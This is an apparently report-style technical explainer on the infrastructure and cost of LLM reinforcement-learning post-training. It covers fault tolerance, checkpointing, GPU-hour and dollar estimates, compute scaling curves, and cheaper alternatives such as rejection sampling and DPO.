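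When training goes wrong, experts usually inspect the curves, logs and sampled answers by hand, guess the cause, change a setting and run the experiment again. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this work they could automate. They injected 16 types of fault into training on a simple arithmetic task, using eight GPUs. Some faults inflated the rewards, some nearly stopped the weight updates, and others ended rollouts too early.

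| Task for the software | Obvious faults | Subtle faults |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fault (F1 score) | 88.0% | 73.9% |
| Identify its type (average F1 score) | 85.5% | 42.2% |

An F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults found. Automatic repairs mitigated the problem in 46 percent of cases. Different faults left recognisable traces, but subtle ones were hard to identify even on a small task with known fault types. Only 11 of the 779 runs had no injected faults, so there is little data on false alarms in healthy runs.

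### Noticing that a machine has failed

*Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 3,000 interruptions a week on a pretraining cluster of 100,000 GPUs and 8.8 failures a week on an inference cluster of 4,000, or about 30 and 2.2 per thousand GPUs. At those rates, Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job would have about 23 failures a week among its 768 training GPUs and 9 among its 4,096 generation GPUs. The estimate is rough because the rates come from other clusters.

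Pretraining systems flag a failure when one GPU goes idle while the others keep working. In reinforcement learning, this rule causes false alarms because a healthy generator may be idle while it waits for a tool. Flagging a failure only when every GPU is idle avoids these false alarms, but a dead trainer may then go unnoticed until the longest rollout ends.

Chen and colleagues built RobustRL, which detects failures using a different rule for each role. It reports a trainer failure if the trainer goes five minutes without running the matrix calculations that training requires, but applies this rule only during the training phase. If a generator produces no tokens for 60 seconds, the system sends it a message and treats it as failed only if it doesn't respond.

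In Microsoft AI's system, each inference server tests itself by generating text and restarts if unhealthy, and the router stops sending requests to servers that fail. A separate monitor restarts the job if too few workers of any kind remain. Another checks whether the number of completed training steps has stopped rising even though every program seems to be running.

### Recovering a generator

When a generator fails, it loses its unfinished rollouts. In the running example, losing a full-length rollout just before it ended would waste at least 11 minutes of generation. RobustRL saves the text after each tool call and, if the generator fails, sends the rollout to another one. This protects agentic tasks well but does little for a long mathematical answer written in a single turn. Belayer, built by Zhou and colleagues, saves the text every 256 tokens, or about every five seconds for one rollout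 at the speed estimated earlier.

Replacing a failed machine took RobustRL 119 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model:

| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Find another machine | 30 |
| Start the container | 30 |
| Start the inference engine | 49 |
| Load the current weights | 10 |

When inference fails, often only the program has crashed and the GPU is still healthy. Belayer prepares for this by keeping a second inference process ready on the same GPU. Separate processes hold the weights and the memory reserved for the KV cache, so both survive the crash. The second process takes over within about a second, up to 42 times as fast as starting the engine from scratch, and uses 1.84 GB of GPU memory while on standby.

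The standby process discards the contents of the KV cache and recomputes them from the saved text, because the failed process may have stopped halfway through writing them. Zhou and colleagues examined 58 reports of serious failures in inference engines. In 48, they found no sign that the fault involved the weights or the reserved cache memory, but the cache contents were reusable in only nine. If the standby process also fails soon after taking over, Belayer treats the GPU as faulty and stops using it.

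### Recovering the trainer

A trainer failure is more disruptive because the training GPUs depend on one another and must all restart. Systems designed for pretraining, such as ByteRobust, restart the whole job. In reinforcement learning, that also discards the rollouts in progress and forces healthy generators to restart.

When a training machine breaks, RobustRL restarts only the trainer. If the generators have their own GPUs, they continue with the weights they already have. To recover quickly, the system can move a machine from the generators to the trainer, and the generators can work with one fewer until a replacement arrives. This requires the trainer and generators to use the same hardware.

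A restarted trainer must have the same weights as the generators, so RobustRL saves a checkpoint after every step. Pretraining systems typically save one every tens or hundreds of steps because their steps take only seconds. A reinforcement learning step takes minutes or hours, so a pause of about 3 seconds to copy the weights to host memory matters little. RobustRL then writes them to disk in the background, which takes about 10 seconds.

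Restarting only the part that failed does not help if a bug causes the same failure every time. RobustRL therefore restarts the whole job, so that engineers can check the code, if the first step fails, the same step fails twice or the trainer repeatedly fails to restart. It also restarts the whole job if a CPU program that coordinates the run fails.

In 100-step runs with models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues killed the trainer about once every ten steps. RobustRL restarted 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as ByteRobust, which took more than 300 seconds to restart.

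| Model and task | Time saved compared with ByteRobust |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 0.8–2.1 hours |
| 32 billion parameters, mathematics | 1.4–1.6 hours |
| 32 billion parameters, software engineering | 3.5–4.5 hours |

The software engineering runs gained most because their rollouts took longest to repeat. On the 8-billion-parameter mathematics task, RobustRL spent over 80 percent of its time on useful computation, compared with about 60 percent for ByteRobust. This measure counts repeated rollouts as useful, so it understates the benefit of not having to repeat them. But the failures were artificial and far more frequent than most teams would see. A run with few failures would save much less. The paper's abstract gives the cluster size as 256 GPUs, while its evaluation section gives 128 for these runs.

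### Recovering an environment

If an environment crashes, the simplest remedy is to restart the rollout from the beginning. In the workload that Zhou and colleagues measured, the median rollout lasted 461 seconds, and a failure rate of 1 percent per action could lengthen the rollout phase by 48.7 percent.

Repeating only the interrupted action is risky. If a command adds a line to a file and the environment crashes before reporting the result, the line may already be there, and running the command again would add it twice. Restoring the files alone isn't enough either, because that doesn't bring back any program the policy had running in memory.

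Belayer therefore saves the files, the running processes and the policy's text at the same point, after an action has finished. It restores all three together, and the policy then writes new actions from there. Saving requires freezing the environment, so the system tries to do this while the policy is writing and the environment has nothing to do. It saves a snapshot when

$$p \times C \ge O$$

where $p$ is the probability of a failure in a step, $C$ is the time needed to redo the work since the last snapshot, and $O$ is the expected delay to the rollout. With $p = 0.005$ and 400 seconds of unsaved work, the expected benefit is 2 seconds. If a snapshot takes 5 seconds and the policy will write for another 4, the delay is only 1 second and the snapshot is worthwhile. If the policy will finish in 1 second, the delay is 4 seconds and Belayer waits.

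The method recovered from environment failures 1.5 to 3.5 times as fast as the baseline. It assumes that the policy cannot change anything outside its container, since restoring a snapshot would not undo a change to a remote database.

Belayer's snapshots address crashes. A hung environment is harder to detect, because a slow test and a stuck one look alike from outside. Microsoft AI limits the number of steps and the time a rollout can take, but with a generous time limit, the system can wait a long time on a stuck environment before ending the rollout.

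### Restarts that reproduce the same run

Microsoft AI made its pretraining reproducible to the last bit, so two runs with the same software, settings and hardware produce identical weights. This required four measures:

- The data loader delivers examples in the same order after a restart.
- Checkpoints include the optimiser state, the random-number generators and the position in the dataset as well as the weights.
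- GPU programs add numbers in a fixed order.
- Communication between GPUs also combines numbers in a fixed order.

After a restart, Microsoft AI's system repeats the steps since the last checkpoint and compares their losses with those recorded before the restart. A difference reveals a fault in the hardware or the recovery procedure. Microsoft AI accepts slower training to make this check possible. For example, it turns off a network feature that speeds up combining results.

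Asynchronous reinforcement learning is much harder to reproduce because the order in which rollouts finish depends on timing. Chen and colleagues found similar but not identical reward curves in synchronous runs, where they could keep the prompts in order, and the curves differed more when generation and training partly overlapped. An engineer who restarts an asynchronous run may therefore never see the original fault again.

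Microsoft AI also reports 90 percent goodput, the ideal duration of a run divided by its actual duration, but this was for pretraining on about 8,000 GPUs rather than reinforcement learning. The run lost 51 hours, or about 400,000 GPU-hours. Of the 51 hours, 18 were due to slower-than-expected computation, 14 to periods without training steps, and 6.5 to repeated steps. The goodput figure is not comparable with RobustRL's 80 percent, which uses a different measure.

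### Rescuing a run that has collapsed

Restoring a checkpoint lets a run recover from a machine failure, but not always from a training collapse. In Microsoft AI's early runs, the mismatch between generator and trainer sometimes made the policy collapse. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the collapse often failed because the damage had begun many steps earlier.

Microsoft AI instead went back to the model from before reinforcement learning and fine-tuned it on about a million successful rollouts saved from the collapsed run. It then resumed reinforcement learning from the new model. Rollouts from several late checkpoints worked better than rollouts from the final one alone, perhaps because they were more varied. This method needed no new sampling, but it did require a separate fine-tuning run with carefully chosen settings. Microsoft AI needed such recoveries less often as it improved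 the system.

### What the open libraries provide

The sixteen libraries in Hugging Face's March 2026 survey coordinate their programs in different ways.

| Method | Libraries | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | verl, SkyRL, NeMo-RL, SLIME, MILES, ROLL, OAT, open-instruct | A large extra system to operate and debug |
| Monarch, a similar system for PyTorch | TorchForge | Also a large extra system |
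| Ordinary Python processes and threads | AReaL, ART, PipelineRL, PRIME-RL, verifiers-rl | Needs other tools to connect several machines |
| Separate web services | Atropos | Developers must handle failures themselves |
| JAX, Google's numerical computing library | Tunix | Works differently from the PyTorch libraries |

A developer specifies how many GPUs and CPUs each component needs, and Ray finds machines for it. Ray can also restart failed components and share rollout data between programs on the same machine without copying it, which helps when a batch takes up tens of gigabytes. The open-instruct library, for example, relies on Ray to recover when an inference engine crashes during a rollout. Hugging Face considers Ray worthwhile for runs that use at least 64 GPUs and last several days. Ordinary Python is easier to debug and may be enough for a team with a fixed set of machines.

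PipelineRL uses Python within each pool of GPUs and a message queue to carry rollouts from one pool to the other. The queue does not start programs or recover them after a failure.

A team that uses a library doesn't have to write the basic loop, the queue or the weight transfer, but it still has to find out why a run failed. Chen and colleagues searched 2,838 issue reports from four libraries (verl, ROLL, OpenRLHF and SLIME) by keyword. They found 284 matches for GPU software errors, 227 for timeouts, 202 for running out of memory and 91 for jobs that hung. A report may match more than one category, and some problems may have come from users' own code.

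Adding better recovery to a library is a substantial project. RobustRL required about 8,000 lines of Python on top of verl, and Belayer about 6,000 lines on top of SLIME.

Hosted services such as Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab introduced in October 2025, take over more of the work. The customer writes the training loop on an ordinary computer and calls functions that sample text, compute gradients and update the weights on the company's GPUs. The company says it handles scheduling and recovery from failures. Tinker trains LoRA adapters, which allows several customers' runs to share GPUs. The customer still has to supply the prompts, environments and rewards, and to notice when one of them is faulty.

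### Small details and staff time

Small choices in the software can decide whether a run succeeds, even when nothing breaks. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's early RLHF results on summarising Reddit posts and listed more than 20 implementation details needed to repeat the work. One was to give a fixed low score to any summary that did not end properly, because the reward model's score for such text was unreliable.

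Microsoft AI's account shows that newer systems are still sensitive to such details. The company's generator ignores the least likely tokens, choosing only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 97 percent. When the trainer included the ignored tokens in its calculation, training could diverge within a few steps. The generator now records which tokens it excluded so that the trainer can exclude them too, which requires storing and sending extra data.

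The upper limit on the importance ratio also needed careful tuning. If it was too high, the policy's choices became increasingly random, and if it was too low, the policy stopped exploring. Microsoft AI now adjusts the limit after every step, typically between 2.5 and 5, to keep the randomness near a target.

No public study appears to have measured how many working hours such a system takes to build and run. Lines of code and issue reports are indirect evidence, and neither includes the time spent on failed experiments. Laboratories' reports describe finished systems, so they are little help in estimating how long a less experienced team would need. The available evidence supports calling the engineering burden large, but is not enough to estimate it in salaries or months.

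## What a whole training run costs

Each step of the running example takes about 6 GPU-hours, 3.8 for generation and 2.2 for the update. A run of 1,000 steps would take about 6,000 GPU-hours and train on 16.4 billion tokens. Supervised training on the same number of tokens would need only the updates, about 2,200 GPU-hours. Including attention raises these estimates to about 9,100 and 3,400 GPU-hours. Either way, the online run takes about 2.7 times as many GPU-hours as supervised training.

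### From GPU-hours to dollars

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that an H800 rents for $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. The H800 has the same peak computing speed as the H100 in the running example. At that price, the online run would cost $9,000 to $18,000 and the supervised run $3,300 to $6,600.

The range is an assumption, not a quoted price, but a rough calculation for the largest customers gives a figure near its lower end. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* puts the cost of renting a gigawatt of computing capacity at $10 to $13 billion a year. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, equal to 1.7 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. These figures imply about $1.30 to $1.70 an hour for the equivalent of one H100.

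The 6,000 GPU-hours include only GPUs that are working, but a developer also pays for GPUs that are waiting. For the four designs on 38 GPUs compared earlier, 1,000 steps would cost:

| Design | Days | GPU-hours paid for | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, separate pools | 14.2 | 13,000 | $19,000–39,000 |
| Synchronous, colocated | 10.1 | 9,200 | $14,000–28,000 |
| One batch ahead | 7.6 | 7,000 | $10,000–21,000 |
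| Continuous generation | 6.6 | 6,000 | $9,000–18,000 |

Other costs come on top of these:

- A reward model as large as the policy would add about 700 GPU-hours, and a reference model about as many again.
- If the system discards 60 percent of its prompt groups because all their rewards are equal, generation takes another 5,700 GPU-hours.
- Tasks with tools need CPUs and memory for the containers.
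- Environments can cost more than the GPUs, since one copy of a website for training agents costs about $20,000.
- Failed runs and preliminary experiments use GPU time without producing the final model.
- The engineers need paying, and a few weeks of one experienced engineer's salary could exceed the whole GPU bill.

For a run of this size, then, the GPUs may well be the smaller part of the budget.

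### Runs with published figures

The largest single runs in the table below come from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), which presents ScaleRL, a training recipe developed at Meta. The paper also gives the GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and for ProRL, an earlier project on prolonged training. The smallest run comes from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026), a study of models trained to solve chess puzzles.

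The costs are estimates that assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. GPUs newer than the H800 probably cost more, so the table gives only a minimum for them, calculated at $1.50.

| Run | Parameters | GPUs | GPU-hours | Estimated cost | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 2,000 steps | 50 million | H200 | 160 | At least $240 | Pretraining, other runs |
| ProRL, about 2,000 steps | 1.5 billion | – | 16,000 | $24,000–48,000 | Pretraining |
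| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 10,400 steps | 671 billion, mixture-of-experts | H800 | 100,000 | $150,000–300,000 | Pretraining, the later stages that produced R1 |
| ScaleRL, 7,100 steps | 17 billion active, mixture-of-experts | GB200 | 50,000 | At least $75,000 | Pretraining, experiments |
| ScaleRL, 7,400 steps | 8 billion | GB200 | 100,000 | At least $150,000 | Pretraining, experiments |
| Whole ScaleRL study | – | GB200 | Over 400,000 | At least $600,000 | Pretraining, staff |

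None of these estimates includes salaries. They also span a wide range even without the $4.71 run on a single gaming card described earlier.

Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours over 10,400 updates, an average of 9.6 per update. This is slightly more than the 9.1 estimated for the running example with attention included, which also uses 512 rollouts per update. The agreement is partly luck, because DeepSeek's model has a different architecture and its rollouts were often shorter than the limit.

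The run used only 3.75 percent as much compute as pretraining the model, according to Khatri and colleagues. Pretraining therefore took about 2.7 million GPU-hours, or $4 to $8 million at the same prices. Reinforcement learning would have needed about 27 times as much compute to match pretraining. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute in a single generation of models, from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

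Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job ran on 4,864 GB300 GPUs and used about 117,000 GPU-hours per day, more than the largest ScaleRL run used in total. Microsoft AI pretrained the base model on about 8,000 GB200 GPUs. If the 51 hours lost in pretraining were a tenth of its duration, as the 90 percent goodput implies, pretraining took about 4 million GPU-hours. The reinforcement learning job would use that many in 35 days.

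Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has reported that reinforcement learning and other post-training for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog relaying the statement, adds that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model. The blog calls this the only quantified disclosure of its kind from a frontier laboratory, but DeepSeek's 3.75 percent is also a quantified ratio, and it is far lower. Cursor's ratio depends on how much compute went into the base model. A company that starts from a model pretrained with little compute can exceed that amount with a much smaller reinforcement learning run than DeepSeek would need.

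### The experiments behind a final run

Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on the final training runs of released models with the companies' total spending on research and development compute. The rest of that total went to things such as experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Other compute per $1 of final runs |
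|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

If the same ratios applied to a team training the running example, its total compute bill would be $40,000 to $190,000 instead of $9,000 to $18,000. A small team that copies a published recipe could need far fewer experiments. Denain and Wu expected the same of companies behind the frontier. Only MiniMax matches that expectation, and its share falls to about 12 percent without its Hailuo video models.

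The totals for Z.ai and MiniMax come from their stock-market filings. The final-run costs are estimates, which Denain and Wu mostly calculated from the number of operations each model needed:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}\times u\times 3600}\times\text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Here $u$ is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the GPUs reach. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. Using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, the same operation costs about 2.3 times as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining with the main text's range, and about 7 times as much with the appendix's.

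In the running example, generation and update together reach about 20 percent of peak speed. Counting idle GPUs in the synchronous design with separate pools lowers this to 9 percent. The example's totals are therefore somewhat optimistic, as is its assumption that supervised training reaches 40 percent.

The ScaleRL study divided its compute similarly, on a smaller scale. Its largest run used at most a quarter of the total, and its two largest together used less than 38 percent. Khatri and colleagues first tested individual design choices, using 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours for each. They then combined the best ones and used 16,000 GPU-hours for each test that removed one of them.

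### How laboratories divide their compute

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, has estimated what laboratories spend on reinforcement learning. Lambert reproduces its chart of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute from a news site's report.

| Use | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training, including reinforcement learning | 5% | 55% |
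| Everything else | 28% | 38% |

This estimate comes from outside both companies, and Lambert's slide labels the later quarters as projections without explaining how they were made. If post-training includes failed experiments, judges and synthetic data, 55 percent is much more than the share spent on the reinforcement learning runs that produced released models. Denain and Wu's figures make that likely, although their data end in 2025 and do not separate pretraining from post-training.

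SemiAnalysis' reporting suggests that the change was recent. In June 2025, its *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small, especially compared with pretraining. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel, also writing for SemiAnalysis, reported that laboratories were focusing on scaling it up.

Spending on pretraining has probably risen even as its share has fallen, because total spending has grown so quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. At growth of three to four times a year, total spending would have risen 20- to 45-fold over the period of the chart. Spending on pretraining would then have at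 least doubled while its share fell from 67 to 7 percent, and spending on post-training would have risen more than 200-fold. If Anthropic's split matched the combined one, its post-training would cost around $5 billion per quarter.

SemiAnalysis' figures can be partly checked against Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, with a larger share for research in 2024. SemiAnalysis gives training a higher share, at least 62 percent, but its figures are for late 2026 and include a second company. Patel (2026) discusses a further shift from serving users to training over the next few years in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He founded SemiAnalysis, so his view is not independent of the chart.

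Lambert argues that reinforcement learning at frontier laboratories takes far more compute than one would estimate from smaller runs. He points to long contexts, model-based graders, tasks that last hours or days, and monitoring of the models' behavior. Most published GPU-hour figures come from mathematics runs, where these factors are small or absent.

### What additional compute buys

Khatri and colleagues measured how the results of reinforcement learning improve with compute. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and set 1,000 of them aside. Every 100 steps, the model answered each of these 16 times, and the share of correct answers was its pass rate. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

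$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling that training approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.60, with $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 4,000 GPU-hours and $B = 2$. It reaches 0.45 after 4,000 GPU-hours, 0.54 after 8,000, 0.582 after 16,000, and only 0.595 after 32,000. With $B = 2$, 90 percent of the possible gain takes three times $C_{\text{mid}}$, and 99 percent takes about ten times.

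The curve separates changes that reduce the compute needed for training from changes that make the final model better. PipelineRL-style continuous generation reached nearly the same ceiling as the usual asynchronous method with less compute. Computing the output layer in 32 bits, which reduces the mismatch between generator and trainer, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Khatri and colleagues combined these and other choices into ScaleRL. When they removed the choices one at a time, most variants ended at a similar pass rate and differed mainly in how much compute they needed. A fix can therefore matter much less in a strong recipe than in a weak one.

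Small experiments can also make the worse method look better. Raising the maximum length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling, and larger batches had the same effect. A developer who compared only the first few thousand GPU-hours would have chosen the shorter length and the smaller batch. Model size mattered even more. The larger mixture-of-experts model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, not counting the extra compute needed to pretrain the larger model.

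To test the forecasts, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed it closely. Such a forecast could help a team like Olmo 3's developers, who ran out of compute while their model was still improving, but it takes a lot of compute because half the run had to finish first. Three repeated runs gave an uncertainty of about 0.02 in the ceiling, so smaller differences between methods are weak evidence that one has a higher ceiling.

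The pass rates also come from problems of the same kind as those used in training. With small batches, the pass rate kept rising while results on other benchmarks stalled. Khatri and colleagues saw similar curves when they trained on mathematics and code together, but left long tasks that use tools for future work.

### More pretraining or more reinforcement learning

The ScaleRL curves start from a fixed pretrained model. Shen and colleagues asked how to split a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Testing many splits on large language models would be very expensive, so they used chess. They pretrained models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of listing possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied GRPO to chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution.

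They applied reinforcement learning to models with 20 to 680 million parameters, in 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning compute. The results fit this formula:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\left(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

$R$ is the share of puzzles the model solves on the first attempt, and $L$ is its loss after pretraining, which measures how badly it predicts human moves. $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute for reinforcement learning, in operations. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference of $10^{20}$ operations.

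For example, if $f(L)$ is 0.50 and $g$ is 0.08, the model solves 42 percent of puzzles with $10^{19}$ operations of reinforcement learning and 50 percent with $10^{20}$. Each further gain of 8 points would take ten times as much compute. Better pretraining helps in two ways, because a lower loss raises $f$ and more tokens raise $g$.

Shen and colleagues then used the formula to find the best division of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning at each budget. The share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from about 20 percent where the best model size was 50 million parameters to 28 percent where it was 680 million. With a small budget, nearly all the compute is best used for pretraining, because reinforcement learning makes little progress from a weak model.

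The formula is a straight-line approximation to only the rising part of an S-shaped curve, and it failed on easy puzzles that the stronger models had nearly mastered. It predicts success only on the first attempt. When a model had 16 attempts at each puzzle, reinforcement learning often added little, and more pretraining was frequently the better use of compute.

To test whether the pattern holds outside chess, Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics and compared versions with 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Longer pretraining again led to better results and faster improvement. This result supports the form of the relationship but does not establish that 20 to 28 percent is the right share for a language model.

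The share also measures operations, not money. If GPUs reach half the utilisation in reinforcement learning that they reach in pretraining, reinforcement learning's 28 percent of the operations takes 44 percent of the GPU-hours. Microsoft AI found a similar gap between operations and time when it compared two architectures for pretraining. Its chosen design needed 3 percent more operations but 18 percent less time to match the quality of the alternative.

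Even after such a correction, the chess result is far below SemiAnalysis's estimate that post-training will take 89 percent of combined pretraining and post-training compute in late 2026. Both figures may be right. A laboratory can pretrain one base model and run reinforcement learning on it many times, as Cursor did, which spreads the pretraining compute over several models. Some skills, such as working through hundreds of tool calls, are also hard to learn from any amount of existing text.

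The compute needed for generation can also affect pretraining. A smaller model uses less compute per rollout, so a developer may choose one and pretrain it for longer than would be best for pretraining alone. Microsoft AI typically uses 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter in its main runs, compared with 100 to 200 in experiments near the point that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. It says it does this because it needs a compact model that will generate a lot of text. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* raises the possibility that reinforcement learning leads developers to overtrain models a hundredfold. In the chess study, by contrast, the best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the usual optimum.

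### Why reported speedups do not multiply

RhymeRL, RollPacker, AReaL and GRESO report speedups for training as a whole of up to 2.6, 2.56, 2.77 and 2.0 times, respectively. These speedups can't simply be multiplied together. Their product, 37, would reduce a step of the running example to 0.16 GPU-hours, but the update alone takes 2.2. Eliminating generation entirely would reduce the step's GPU-hours by a factor of only 2.7.

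Each further improvement to generation also acts on a smaller part of the step. Halving the example's 3.8 GPU-hours of generation reduces the step's GPU-hours by a factor of 1.46. A second method that halves generation again brings the total reduction to a factor of 1.9, not 1.46 × 1.46 = 2.1. The combined gain is smaller still if both methods save the same idle time, or if their reported gains are relative to slower baselines.

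A cheaper step also saves less if training then needs more steps, so Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the cost of reaching a given quality. For training that follows the ScaleRL curve, the compute needed to reach pass rate $q$ is

$$C(q) = C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{q-R_0}{A-q}\right)^{1/B}$$

The earlier example has a starting pass rate of 0.30 and a ceiling of 0.60. A new method might halve $C_{\text{mid}}$ to 2,000 GPU-hours but lower the ceiling to 0.55, perhaps because it uses older rollouts.

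| Target pass rate | Original method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5,700 GPU-hours | 4,000 GPU-hours |
| 0.54 | 8,000 GPU-hours | 9,800 GPU-hours |
| 0.58 | 15,000 GPU-hours | Never reached |

The new method takes less compute to reach a modest target but is useless for reaching an ambitious one, so a single speedup figure can't describe it. Measuring only throughput would miss this difference.

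Such comparisons are rare. Only 12 of the 80 surveyed methods reported both system and learning gains. Gholipour and colleagues point to a division between two research communities. Systems researchers try to produce a given set of rollouts with fewer resources, while algorithm researchers try to reduce the number of rollouts that learning requires, and each group tends to measure only the kind of gain it works on.

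The compute required is probably another reason. Measuring decoding speed can take as few as five training steps, but measuring the compute needed to reach a high pass rate means training both the new method and the baseline until they reach it. Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 GPU-hours for each of their longer tests. At that scale, one such comparison would take 32,000 GPU-hours, more than five times as much as the whole running example.

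## Cheaper methods and what they give up

Online reinforcement learning is expensive largely because it repeats generation, scoring and weight transfer throughout training. Four simpler methods do some of this work less often or skip it.

| Method | Generation | Scoring | Weight transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reinforcement learning | Throughout | Throughout | Throughout |
| Rejection sampling, then supervised training | Once, beforehand | Once | None |
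| DPO | Once, or never if answer pairs already exist | Once | None |
| Repeated DPO | Once per round | Once per round | Once per round |
| On-policy distillation | Throughout | Throughout, by a teacher model | Throughout |

### Training on the best answers

In rejection sampling, the starting model writes several answers to each prompt, a program or reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the best ones. Generation can run as a separate job on whatever machines are free, so the training machines don't sit idle while a long answer finishes.

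If a quarter of the running example's 512 rollouts are correct, 3.8 GPU-hours of generation produce 128 answers to train on. One training pass over them takes about 0.55 GPU-hours, and the developer can repeat it with other learning rates without generating new answers.

With this method, the model learns nothing from its wrong answers. Training also favours easy problems if the developer keeps every correct answer, because a problem that the model solves seven times in eight contributes seven answers, while one that it solves once in eight contributes one. GRPO gives the correct answers to both problems the same total weight, because each of the seven has an advantage of 0.38 and the single success has an advantage of 2.65.

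The answers also become outdated as the policy changes. In the DeepSeekMath experiment described earlier, training on correct answers from the starting model fell behind training on correct answers newly sampled from the current model.

### How DPO avoids generation and a reward model

DPO learns from pairs in which someone has marked one answer as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the best possible policy is

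$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible answer, but the equation can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trained policy in place of $\pi^*$ leaves one log-ratio for each answer:

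$$h(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The DPO loss for a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$ is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The log-ratios replace a reward model's scores. Computing the loss requires only the probabilities of existing texts, so training involves no generation.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the better answer a log-probability of −120 and the worse one −110. Training starts from the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. Later, the policy gives the better answer −115 and the worse one −120. The log-ratios are now 5 and −10, their difference times $\beta$ is 1.5, and the loss is 0.20. The gradient on this pair has shrunk to 36 percent of its initial size, because the policy already ranks the answers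 correctly.

A weakness of this loss is that it can fall even when the better answer becomes less likely. If the log-probabilities had instead fallen to −130 and −135, the log-ratios would be −10 and −25, and the loss would again be 0.20, but the better answer would be about 22,000 times less likely than before. The probability it lost must go to other answers, which nobody has compared.

### What DPO saves

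For each token, DPO takes about 8 operations per parameter, 2 for the reference model's forward pass and 6 for the policy's forward and backward passes. GRPO also takes 8 without a reference model, 2 for generation and 6 for the update, and a reference model raises the total to 10. DPO's advantage is that it never decodes one token at a time. Processing the running example's 16.4 million tokens takes about 2.9 GPU-hours with DPO and 6.7 with GRPO and a reference model. DPO's reference probabilities never change, so the developer can store them and cut later passes over the same data to 2.2 GPU-hours.

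DPO also removes the engineering that a live generator requires, including weight transfers, staleness limits and corrections for rollout-training mismatch, but someone still has to produce and judge the preference pairs.

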